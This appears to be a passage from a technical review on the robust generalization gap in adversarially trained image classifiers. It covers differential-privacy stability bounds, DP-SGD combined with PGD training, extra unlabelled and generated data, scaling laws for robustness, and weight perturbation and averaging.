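If replacing one training example barely changes the trained network, the network cannot behave very differently on that example than on a new one. Kulynych and colleagues proved that when training is stable enough in this sense, every property function, including the loss after a PGD attack, has nearly the same distribution on training and unseen examples. Differential privacy, a standard for protecting the people whose data go into a computation, provides the required stability. However, the guarantee is informative only at privacy levels much stricter than those in common use, and it does not by itself make a network robust.

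### TV stability and differential privacy

Training usually involves randomness in the initial parameters, the choice of batches and any added noise. Let Pr(K | S) be the probability that training on the set S produces parameters in some set K. Two training sets are neighbours if they have the same size and differ in one example.

Training is TV stable at level τ if, for all neighbours S and S′ and every set K,

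Pr(K | S) ≤ Pr(K | S′) + τ.

In other words, replacing one training example moves the distribution of trained models by at most τ in total variation distance. Differential privacy has two parameters, ε and δ, and requires instead that

Pr(K | S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(K | S′) + δ.

If K has probability 10% under S′ and δ is zero, the probability of K under S is at most about 11% at ε = 0.1 and about 27% at ε = 1. The term δ allows for rare failures, and researchers usually set it below 1/n for n training examples. TV stability is the special case where ε = 0 and δ = τ.

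Privacy requires more than TV stability. For example, a procedure that publishes its entire training set with probability 1%, and otherwise returns a fixed network, is TV stable at level 0.01. This would be unacceptable to a hospital, but it has little effect on matching because it changes the mean of any test function by at most 0.01. Differential privacy is attractive because it comes with established training methods and proofs.

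A training procedure that depends on the data must be randomized to have this kind of stability. A deterministic procedure gives one parameter vector for each training set, so if replacing an example changes even the last decimal place of one parameter, the total variation distance between the two output distributions is 1. Private training therefore adds noise so that neighbouring training sets produce overlapping distributions of parameters.

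### The premises of the guarantee

The argument for matching has three premises:

1. Training is TV stable at level τ.
2. Training examples and unseen examples are independent draws from one distribution D.
3. The property depends only on the example and the trained parameters.

Kulynych and colleagues conclude that the property's distribution on training examples is within total variation (TV) distance τ of its distribution on unseen examples. TV stability at level τ therefore implies distributional generalization at the same level.

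A developer can ensure stability through the design of the training procedure, which here includes every use of the data. If the developer trains fifty networks and keeps the one that is most robust on the training set, that selection must be stable too. The premise about the distribution concerns the data, so no training method can ensure it for photographs that come from a different source.

The restriction on properties allows any PGD attack, and even attacks not yet invented, provided they use only the example and the network.

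None of this implies that the network is robust on new examples. To conclude that, the developer also needs high robust accuracy on the training set. The theorem then guarantees that robust accuracy on new examples is, on average, at most τ lower.

### Swapping one training example

The proof compares a training example with a new one by exchanging their roles:

1. Draw n − 1 examples, which together form a set R, and two more examples z and z′, all independently from D.
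2. Train on R together with z to obtain parameters θ. The pair (z, θ) then consists of a training example and a trained network, and the pair (z′, θ) of an unseen example and the same network.
3. Exchange the names of z and z′ in the unseen case. Since both are independent draws from D, the pair (z′, θ) has the same distribution as (z, θ′), where θ′ comes from training on R together with z′.
4. Compare (z, θ) with (z, θ′). The example is now the same in both pairs, and the two training sets are neighbours. For fixed R, z and z′, TV stability limits the difference in the probability of any event to τ.
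5. Average over R, z and z′. An average of differences that are all at most τ is also at most τ.

For example, for a fixed z, the event that a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts makes the network misclassify z corresponds to the set of parameter vectors for which the attack succeeds. TV stability applies to every set, even one whose members nobody could list, so the probability of a successful attack changes by at most τ. Unlike the stability bounds of Tian and Mao, this bound does not depend on how far the perturbation moves when the parameters change.

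Step 3 fails if the unseen examples follow a different distribution, because exchanging the names would then change the result. Step 4 fails if the property also depends on the training set. The event would then differ between R with z and R with z′, so stability of the parameters alone would not be enough.

The same proof works within a group of examples. If z and z′ are both random photographs of cats, the average difference in robust accuracy on cats is at most τ, so TV stability also implies the subgroup version of distributional generalization.

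It also excludes the artificial procedure in which a single coin toss decides whether a lookup table gets all the training labels right or all of them wrong. After training on S, the table's entries for the examples in S are certain to be all right or all wrong. If another example replaces z in the training set, a separate coin toss decides the entry for z, so the probability that the entries for S are all right or all wrong falls to one half. The procedure therefore cannot be TV stable at any level below 0.5, even though its training and test results match on average.

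Kulynych and colleagues prove a weaker bound for individual training runs. If training is TV stable at level τ and uses at least 2/τ² examples, the average absolute gap is at most 4τ for every test function. At τ = 0.05, the bound is 20 percentage points and requires at least 800 examples. They also cite an earlier result that differential privacy limits the gap to a multiple of ε with high probability when the training set is large enough.

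### From a privacy budget to a bound on the gap

A short calculation converts ε and δ into a level of TV stability. Kulynych and colleagues derive the result from the errors of a statistical test that tries to tell which of two neighbouring sets a model came from. The same inequalities can be written directly in terms of probabilities. For any set K, let p = Pr(K | S) and q = Pr(K | S′). Differential privacy gives

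p ≤ e^ε · q + δ.

It also applies to the complement of K, with the two training sets exchanged:

1 − q ≤ e^ε · (1 − p) + δ.

Adding the inequalities gives

1 + (p − q) ≤ e^ε · (1 − (p − q)) + 2δ,

and solving for p − q gives

p − q ≤ τ, where τ = (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

Usual values of δ hardly matter here. If δ is 0.00001, it adds less than 0.00001 to τ.

This formula is the tightest possible conversion from differential privacy to TV stability. Suppose the training set is a single bit, and the procedure returns that bit with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite bit otherwise. The procedure satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, and its output distributions for the two possible training sets are exactly τ apart. The match between training and unseen examples can still be closer than τ. At ε = 1, τ is 0.46, but if the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the distance between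 the training and test distributions of pairs is 0.23.

Earlier bounds were much weaker. The simplest, e^ε − 1 + δ, exceeds 1 once ε is above about 0.69, so it excludes nothing beyond that point. Another, based on the information a trained model carries about its training examples, is ε itself, so it excludes nothing once ε reaches 1.

These figures assume that ε describes the replacement of one example. Many privacy analyses instead compare a training set with the same set plus or minus one example. Papers do not always use one definition consistently. In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) define neighbours as sets that differ by one sample, then explain this as adding or removing a data point. Kulynych and colleagues use sets of equal size in their theorem, but add an example when they analyse the random choice of batches.

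Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so the factor e^ε applies twice. An (ε, δ) guarantee for adding or removing an example therefore becomes a (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) guarantee for replacing one. The table shows the effect on τ when δ is zero. The last column assumes a replacement guarantee and an average robust accuracy of 90% on the training set.

| ε | τ if ε concerns replacement | τ if ε concerns adding or removing | Robust accuracy guaranteed on unseen examples |
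|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 66% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.999 | none |
| 8 | 0.999 | above 0.999 | none |

### What remains at budgets used in practice

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), which introduced the standard method for training neural networks privately, describes a single-digit ε as a modest privacy budget. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies an ε of at most 1 as strong formal protection and an ε of at most 10 as reasonable. The experiments in *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) use ε values from 1 to 20.

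At ε = 8 or 10, the theorem allows almost any gap. Even at ε = 1, it allows a gap of 46 percentage points, only slightly less than the 50 points that Schmidt and colleagues measured without differential privacy. Limiting the gap to 10 points requires an ε of at most about 0.2, and limiting it to 5 points requires at most about 0.1. If ε is defined for adding or removing an example, these values halve.

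The gap can be small even when the guarantee is weak, because the theorem covers the worst pair of neighbouring training sets and every possible test function. A particular network under a PGD attack may do much better. The analysis of private training is also pessimistic, since it assumes that an attacker sees every intermediate step of training. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) tested networks trained on MNIST at ε = 2 against attackers of increasing power, and found much better privacy than the proven level in the most realistic setting. However, these attacks give only a lower bound on how much a network leaks, so they do not replace the proof.

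Kulynych and colleagues measured gaps in ordinary accuracy, not robustness, on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The gap between training and test accuracy on the group that the network classified worst grew as ε increased. In one comparison, this group was blond men, with 1,387 training images and 180 test images. Standard training gave 99% accuracy on the training images and 42% on the test images, a gap of 57 points. Private training gave 41% and 29%, which reduced the gap to 12 points, mainly because the network no longer fit this group.

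Drawing images from small groups more often during private training raised accuracy on blond men to 96% on the training set and 85% on the test set. Applying the same design principle to PGD robustness would require replacing the extra sampling with adversarial training.

### Clipping, noise and PGD in private training

The standard private training method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) lists Google and Meta among its users. Each training step proceeds as follows:

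1. Choose a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters separately for each example.
3. Clip each gradient. If its Euclidean length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size and take an ordinary training step with the result.

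With C = 1, for instance, clipping turns a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, into (0.6, 0.8). Adding or removing an example then changes the sum by at most C, and replacing one changes it by at most 2C. Since the noise is proportional to C, how well it can hide such a change depends only on σ. Without clipping, a single unusual example could shift the sum too far for any fixed amount of noise to hide.

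Each noisy step reveals little, but training takes thousands of steps. Privacy accounting combines the privacy loss from all of them into a single ε for a given δ. This ε depends on σ, the batch size and the number of steps. The clipping limit and the learning rate do not affect it, so a developer can adjust both without changing the proven guarantee, as Bu and Zhang emphasize.

To add PGD training to this procedure, the developer runs PGD on each example in the chosen batch against the current parameters, then computes and clips the parameter gradient on the perturbed input. The perturbation depends only on that example and on parameters that earlier steps have already protected with noise. Each example therefore still contributes one clipped gradient, and the usual privacy accounting applies.

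If training uses several perturbed copies of an example, the developer can average their gradients and clip the average, which keeps the example's total contribution within C. If each copy contributes its own clipped gradient instead, one example can shift the sum several times as far. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that such copies require careful accounting and greatly increase the time and memory needed for training. Even with a single copy, computing a separate gradient for every example takes time and memory beyond what the attack needs.

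### What privacy costs in robust accuracy

Stability is likely to conflict with high robust accuracy on the training set. The bound on the gap applies in both directions, so average robust accuracy can be at most τ higher on the training set than on unseen examples. Adversarially trained networks withstand attacks on nearly all their training images partly by memorizing difficult ones, which a very stable procedure cannot do. If a dataset is too small for any method to be robust on new examples, a small τ keeps robust accuracy low on the training set too.

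Most experiments on the robustness of privately trained networks have not used adversarial training. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with and without DP-SGD, at a privacy budget below 5. Accuracy on unperturbed test images was 99.1% without privacy and 96.5% with it. Under 40-step PGD with a maximum-norm perturbation limit of 0.1, accuracy fell to 80.4% and 60.9%, widening the gap from 2.6 points to 19.5. At a limit of 0.3, both networks misclassified nearly every image. Private networks trained with more noise were less robust.

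Private training can also make a network look more robust than it is. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained two small network architectures on MNIST with various noise levels and clipping limits. Every private network with one architecture was less robust to PGD than the ordinary one, but some private networks with the other architecture seemed more robust. When the noise and clipping limit were both high, the success rate of PGD stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%, even at a budget of 0.3.

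Boenisch and colleagues attribute this plateau to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are of little use for finding adversarial examples that exist nearby. They therefore also used an attack that needs only the predicted labels, and concluded that the private networks were not really more robust. Gradient masking does not invalidate the matching theorem, which also covers attacks that don't use gradients. But a developer who sees high PGD accuracy on the training set could mistake masking for robustness, and PGD accuracy on the test set would give the same false impression.

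Theory gives some support to the view that noise harms robustness. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound on the loss under attack for a simple network trained with DP-SGD. The bound's privacy-noise term grows with the square root of the number of training steps. This is consistent with harm, but an upper bound cannot prove it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports a related trade-off in defences against attempts to reconstruct training data. These defences do not use differential privacy, but networks that leaked less were also less robust.

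Bu and Zhang dispute that private training must reduce robustness. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only a final linear layer on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2 and without adversarial training, settings chosen for accuracy on unperturbed images gave 0.2% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 4/255, while settings chosen for robustness gave 68.9%. The two layers had the same privacy guarantee and differed only in learning rate and clipping limit. The best non-private layer in the same comparison reached 53.6%, although its settings came from a search at 2/255.

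They also prove that clipping can help in a simple linear problem with two classes, one more spread out than the other. Clipping prevents examples of the spread-out class from dominating the gradient, so the decision boundary can settle closer to the best position under attack. The proof covers a classifier that learns only the boundary's position, with its weights fixed.

Bu and Zhang are also among the few to combine DP-SGD with adversarial training. They trained the linear layer on PGD perturbations at 2/255 and tested it at several maximum-norm budgets, with the following accuracies in percent.

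| Attack budget | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.5 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 93.4 |
| 2/255 | 83.8 | 85.3 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| 4/255 | 75.6 | 77.7 | 78.6 | 83.1 |
| 8/255 | 53.6 | 56.9 | 57.8 | 67.0 |

Privacy lowers accuracy more as the attack budget rises. At ε = 2, the drop is 3 percentage points on unperturbed images and 13 points at a budget of 8/255. Under the Euclidean norm, privacy has almost no effect on accuracy. After training at a budget of 0.25, accuracy at a budget of 0.5 was between 70.5% and 72.4% with privacy and 71.2% without it.

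The absolute figures need caution, because 67% accuracy at 8/255 is surprisingly high for a linear layer on features that were not trained to be robust. In the tests without adversarial training, single-step FGSM was also almost as strong as PGD. At ε = 2, accuracy was 69.7% under FGSM and 68.9% under PGD. This would be expected if the attack perturbed the inputs of the linear layer, where the gradient changes little between steps, but it is unusual for an attack on the pixels of a deep network. When Bu and Zhang trained whole networks on CelebA, accuracy at ε = 2 was 24.5% under FGSM at 2/255 and only 1.3% under PGD. The CIFAR-10 table is therefore better evidence of how private training compares with non-private training than of robustness to changes in an image.

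The guarantee is too weak to be useful in these experiments. At ε = 2, τ is at least 0.76, so even if the private layer had withstood every attack on its training images, the theorem would guarantee at most 24% robust accuracy on new ones, less than half of the 53.6% in the table. The guarantee would cover the CIFAR-10 images used to train the layer, but not the ImageNet images used for pretraining. None of these experiments achieves high robust accuracy with an ε near 0.1, which is needed to keep the gap within 5 points.

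### Gradient noise without a privacy proof

When the training data are not sensitive, a developer may want a close match without all the drawbacks of private training. Kulynych and colleagues therefore tried a simpler method, which adds Gaussian noise to the gradients in standard PGD training but does not clip them.

They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, adding noise with a standard deviation σ between 0 and 0.01, where σ is an absolute value rather than a multiple of a clipping limit. The robust generalization gap was about 30 percentage points without noise and less than 10 points at every nonzero noise level they tried.

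With noise of σ = 0.0005, robust test accuracy was higher than after standard adversarial training and comparable to that with early stopping. As the noise increased, robust test accuracy declined, but the gap stayed small.

The gap probably shrank in large part because robust accuracy on the training set fell. Rice and colleagues reached about 53% robust test accuracy with early stopping on a network of the same depth. If the noisy network did about as well, a gap below 10 points means its robust training accuracy was below 63%. On this estimate, the noise mainly stopped the network from fitting training images in ways that did not help with new ones. It did not produce the high robust training accuracy that the design principle requires.

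This method has no privacy proof, so the matching theorem gives no guarantee for it. Without clipping, nothing limits how far one example can move the gradient. Clipping alone would not solve the problem at the most successful noise level. Suppose a batch has 128 examples, each gradient has length at most 1, and the noise applies to the average gradient. Replacing one example can then move the average by 2/128, or about 0.016, which is 31 times the noise of 0.0005. An observer of this step could tell almost with certainty which of the two examples the batch contained.

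The networks in this experiment trained on PGD perturbations, but the paper does not specify the attack or the number of steps used to measure robust accuracy. It also reports no repeated runs or error bars here, though it does for some of its other experiments. The drop from about 30 points to under 10 is so large that it is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but the advantage in robust test accuracy at σ = 0.0005 and the comparison with early stopping are less certain. Boenisch and colleagues found that noisy training can mask gradients, so it would be worth testing the networks with AutoAttack or an attack that uses only predicted labels.

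The experiment also does not show that the noise was effective because it resembled private training. On CelebA, Kulynych and colleagues also reduced the gap for the worst group by penalizing large weights more strongly and by training for less time, neither of which adds noise.

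## More data and regularization

The robust generalization gap can shrink because robust accuracy rises on the test set or because it falls on the training set, but only the first is an improvement. If robust accuracy is 90% in training and 50% in testing, either raising test accuracy to 80% or lowering training accuracy to 60% would reduce the gap to 10 points. The gradient noise that Kulynych and colleagues added probably narrowed the gap largely by lowering robust training accuracy. Extra training images have raised robust test accuracy, by a wide margin on CIFAR-10.

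### Equal gaps, unequal networks

In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight training methods on the same wide residual network. They report robust test accuracy under 10-step PGD and the gap between training and test. Robust training accuracy is the sum of the two. The table shows five of the methods, in percent, at budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Each figure is rounded separately.

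| Method | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | Gap | ImageNet, training | ImageNet, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA | 68.2 | 57.9 | 10.4 | 60.4 | 44.9 | 15.5 |
| SGLR | 66.9 | 57.5 | 9.4 | 64.2 | 44.5 | 19.7 |
| UIAT | 66.6 | 58.7 | 7.9 | 60.0 | 45.3 | 14.7 |
| AWP | 64.7 | 57.8 | 6.9 | 58.0 | 45.1 | 12.8 |
| HICAT | 64.7 | 61.9 | 2.9 | 56.6 | 47.9 | 8.7 |

CFA weights the classes differently during training, SGLR gradually softens the labels, and AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs. On CIFAR-10, CFA and AWP are almost equally robust on test images. AWP's gap between training and test robustness is 3.5 points smaller than CFA's only because AWP is less robust on training images. Luo and colleagues' method, HICAT, has a smaller gap than AWP because it is 4 points more robust on test images, while matching AWP on training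 images.

HICAT builds on UIAT. In addition to attacking each image, UIAT perturbs it in the direction that lowers the loss, and uses the network's confident prediction on the result as a target for the attacked image. Luo and colleagues found that this confidence often came from the background instead of the object. HICAT therefore trains a small auxiliary network to estimate whether each image's background helps or misleads, and subtracts a corresponding share of the background's contribution from the target.

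All these gaps are far below the 50-point gap that Schmidt and colleagues reported. Training lasted only 100 epochs, and the last cut in the learning rate came at epoch 90, which left little time for robust overfitting. The comparison also comes from the developers of the winning method, so it needs independent confirmation.

### Unlabelled images

Schmidt and colleagues' theorem on sample size implies that robustness can require many more examples than ordinary accuracy. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the additional examples need no human labels. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

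1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Let this classifier label the unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on both sets with a robust method such as TRADES.

The ordinary classifier can label the images because high accuracy without an attack takes comparatively few examples. In the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues, even poor labels are enough. If two thirds of them are correct, the wrong third cancels half of the correct ones, and the average of label times input still points along the class centre, with a third of the signal that fully correct labels would give. The noise in this average shrinks as the number of inputs grows, so the direction becomes accurate. Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training needs only a constant factor more inputs than fully labelled training, although the ratio between their two bounds is 72.

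*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* added 500,000 images to the CIFAR-10 training set from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. A classifier selected the 50,000 most suitable images for each class, and the researchers excluded any close to a test image. Robust training on the enlarged set gave 62.5% test accuracy under their strongest PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave 96.4% accuracy without an attack and 0% under it, so the extra images improved robustness only when combined with robust training.

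Extra training images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, improved robustness almost as much with machine-made labels as with their true labels. The dataset has 73,000 core images and 531,000 extra labeled images, which made the comparison possible. At a budget of 4/255, robust test accuracy was 75.3% with the core images alone, 86.0% after adding the extra images with machine-made labels, and 86.4% after adding them with their true labels.

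Adding more unlabelled data brings diminishing returns, however. On CIFAR-10, 100,000 unlabelled images gave about half the improvement of 500,000, though Carmon and colleagues warn that tuning difficulties make this trend hard to measure. Unlabelled data also helps less when some of it is irrelevant. In the Gaussian problem, if only a share α of the unlabelled inputs belongs to the task, the required number of relevant inputs grows by a factor of 1/α. In practice, robustness still improved noticeably when half of the added images were random.

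Carmon and colleagues reported robustness only on test images. Rice and colleagues showed that early stopping was still needed when they added unlabelled images to the training data.

### Generated images

Suitable photographs are not always available, so researchers also use generative models, which produce new images that resemble those in a collection. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) used generative models trained only on the original training set. Their networks reached 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 33.49% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, beating the previous best results by 8.96 and 3.29 points.

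This is surprising, because a generator trained only on the 50,000 training images has no information beyond them. Part of the explanation may be that a network can lower its loss on 50,000 fixed images by memorizing them, but can hardly memorize a practically endless supply of variations. Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic random data, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, can improve robustness, which suggests that the benefit does not come only from realism.

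*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer generator with more realistic output and reached 70.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

Luo and colleagues tested how extra data affects the gap by training the same methods with Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 unlabelled images, and separately with 50,000 generated images. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with each cell showing robust test accuracy under AutoAttack followed by the gap under 10-step PGD.

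| Method | Original images only | With 500,000 unlabelled | With 50,000 generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA | 51.9, gap 10.4 | 54.3, gap 8.7 | 53.4, gap 8.9 |
| SGLR | 52.1, gap 9.4 | 54.0, gap 10.8 | 53.8, gap 11.3 |
| UIAT | 52.2, gap 7.9 | 55.2, gap 9.0 | 54.6, gap 9.4 |
| AWP | 51.9, gap 6.9 | 53.8, gap 5.9 | 53.3, gap 6.1 |
| HICAT | 54.6, gap 2.9 | 57.6, gap 2.0 | 58.1, gap 2.1 |

Every method became more robust on test images with either addition, but the gap between robust training and test accuracy widened for SGLR and UIAT. With the unlabelled images, UIAT's test accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 3 points, while its gap under PGD grew by 1 point. If test accuracy under PGD rose by about as much as under AutoAttack, robust training accuracy rose by about 4 points. A developer who judged these networks by the gap alone would reject the ones that are more robust on test images.

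Added images also make "the training set" ambiguous. A gap measured on the original training photographs reflects how far the network has memorized them, while one measured on all the training images also reflects any difference between photographs and generated pictures. The generated pictures may not follow the distribution D that the matching theorem assumes. A privacy guarantee for the original photographs would have to cover the training of both the generator and the classifier.

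Luo and colleagues also claim that HICAT with 200,000 generated images nearly matches Gowal and colleagues' result with 100 million (62.17% against 62.20%). But Gowal and colleagues report 66.10%, almost 4 points higher than the 62.20% used in this comparison, so the claim is doubtful.

### A scaling law for robustness

If more images and larger networks keep helping, the obvious question is how far this can go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They used several generators, whose quality they measured by the Fréchet inception distance F. This distance compares statistics of generated and real images, and is zero for a perfect generator. For a network with N parameters and D training images,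 they fitted the formula

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + F)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + F)^0.16.

The formula gives the TRADES loss on test images under attack as a sum of three terms. The first term falls as the network grows, and the second falls as the dataset grows. The third remains however large both become. Poor images raise the third term and reduce how much of the loss additional images can remove. The formula predicted the losses for two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

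They convert loss into robust accuracy with a linear formula, accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. The best generator in the study had F = 1.65. Using both formulas gives the following predictions.

| Parameters | Training images | F | Loss | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 267 million | 50 million | 1.65 | 0.75 | 69% |
| 267 million | 500 million | 1.65 | 0.70 | 73% |
| 2.67 billion | 500 million | 1.65 | 0.67 | 75% |
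| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

These accuracies were measured under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to give values about one point higher than AutoAttack does. Training on ten times as many images adds about 4 points here, and using a network ten times as large adds about 2 more.

The law implied that Wang and colleagues' network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, about one point more than theirs. A larger run on 500 million images reached 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on unperturbed images. The 73.71% was a record in 2024, but the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 compilation is about 1.6 points higher.

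In the runs used to fit the scaling law, the networks were trained on almost every generated image only once, so they had little opportunity to memorize any image. Robust accuracy on those images should therefore be close to robust accuracy on new images from the same generator, with both well below 100%. This is an inference, because Bartoldson and colleagues do not report training accuracy. One network they trained only on generated images still reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

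### The ceiling near 90%

According to the law, even unlimited data of perfect quality would leave robust accuracy near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 processors of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that something other than the network caused the remaining errors. They had three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 classify the perturbed versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network.

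The three people were right about 64% of the time. Assuming they would recognize all the other 7,371 images, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid, and in 39% of these most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

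The agreement between 90% for the law and 90.46% for people is less impressive than it looks. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a second formula, which gives a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, corresponding to about 87%. Both limits lie far outside the range of the experiments. People also did not recognize all of the original images, since their accuracy on the perturbed versions was only about 25% lower than on the originals. Some of the missing 9.5 points therefore reflect small, blurry pictures that are hard to recognize even without an attack. The perturbations were designed to fool one particular network, and another network's might mislead people more or less often.

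Such a ceiling would still affect the gap between robust accuracy on training and test points, because a network can memorize the labels of training images even when a perturbation can make them look like another class. If no network can exceed 90% robust accuracy on new images, a network with 100% robust training accuracy must have a gap of at least 10 points. Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that attacks during training also create invalid images, which is consistent with Dong and colleagues' view that some perturbed images should have less confident labels.

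A perturbed image of a horse can look like a dog to a person without being numerically close to any photograph of a dog, so the wide separation that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes need not contradict the ceiling.

### Perturbing and averaging the weights

Other methods change how the network learns from the images it already has. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) introduced adversarial weight perturbation in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. It extends the min-max objective by a second attack, this time on the parameters:

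min over θ of max over v of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ γ of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ].

The perturbation v is the same for all images in a batch, and its size in each layer is limited to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights. A training step proceeds as follows:

1. Run PGD on each image in the batch.
2. Move the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss on the perturbed images.
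3. Compute the gradient of the loss at these disturbed weights.
4. Return to the original weights and apply the update there.

Weight perturbation favours weights around which the loss is flat. Suppose a network had a single weight w and its loss had two valleys. Near w = 1 the loss is 0.10 + 50(w − 1)², and near w = 3 it is 0.20 + 5(w − 3)². Ordinary training would favour the first valley because its minimum is lower. If an adversary can shift w by 0.1 from the minimum, the worst loss is 0.60 in the first valley and 0.25 in the second, so weight perturbation favours the second.

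It is unclear whether the method helps because of flatness. Kim and colleagues found that most measures of flatness hardly predicted the robust generalization gap. The disturbance also makes it harder to fit the training images closely, and Luo and colleagues' comparison with CFA shows that this alone can narrow the gap without any benefit on test images.

Weight averaging is simpler and does not change the training steps. Alongside the current weights θ, the developer keeps a running average,

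θ̄ ← 0.995 · θ̄ + 0.005 · θ,

and uses θ̄ for the final network. The factor 0.995 is the one in Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments. With this factor, the influence of any one step on the average halves after about 138 further steps, so θ̄ smooths out fluctuations from batch to batch while following the longer trend.

Data augmentation alters the training images, for instance by cutting out patches. Rice and colleagues and Carmon and colleagues both found that it did little for robustness. But *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports significant improvements when augmentation is combined with weight averaging.

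Another form of regularization replaces hard labels with the predictions of a robust "teacher" network. The results vary greatly, and a more robust teacher can make the new network less robust. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace this to particular training images. They trained 60 networks of each architecture with different methods and random seeds, and counted the images that all 60 misclassified when their robust test accuracy peaked. Of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, all 60 small MobileNets misclassified 8,979, and all 60 of the 34-layer wide residual networks misclassified 1,559.

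A teacher that is confident about such images pushes the new network to memorize noise in them, because the new network cannot represent the features the teacher relies on. This does not happen when the teacher is uncertain about them. Lee and Chung prove the effect for a two-layer network whose weights cannot respond to one of two useful features, and find the corresponding pattern in experiments on real images. The small network fails on almost 9,000 training images, which lowers its robust training accuracy, but trying to force that accuracy up damages its performance on new images.

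### When more data widens a different gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that added data can widen what they call the "cross generalization gap", which seems to contradict the benefits of more data. This gap is the test loss of a robustly trained model minus that of an ordinarily trained one, both measured on unperturbed inputs. It differs from the robust generalization gap, which compares a single model's results on training and held-out points.

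The simplest case has one coordinate x, which averages 1 for class +1 and −1 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier is a single weight w between −1 and 1, and the loss is −ywx. Let u be the average of yx over the training examples. Ordinary training sets w to 1 if u is positive and to −1 if it is negative. Robust training does the same when |u| exceeds γ, but otherwise sets w to zero, because an attacker who can shift each x by up to γ could then reverse the sign of u. The expected gap can be calculated from the normal distribution.

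| Training examples | Gap at γ = 0.5 | Gap at γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

With one example, both classifiers are poor. At the smaller budget, ordinary training learns the right sign sooner, so the gap grows at first. It closes once the average reliably exceeds γ and both methods choose the same weight. At the larger budget, more data only make it clearer that an attacker can overwhelm the signal. Robust training gives up the coordinate, ordinary training keeps it, and the gap approaches 1. (Chen and colleagues state a limit of 2, which would require robust training to reverse the weight, but a weight of zero gives a lower robust loss.)

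Chen and colleagues prove the same pattern for many coordinates. More data are certain to help eventually only if the budget is smaller than the signal in every useful coordinate. The result concerns how much robust training lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs, not whether robustness carries over to new inputs. For photographs at the usual budget, the evidence so far suggests that more data reduce this loss of accuracy. With Carmon and colleagues' unlabelled images, the difference in accuracy on unperturbed test images between ordinary and robust networks fell from about 11 points to about 7.

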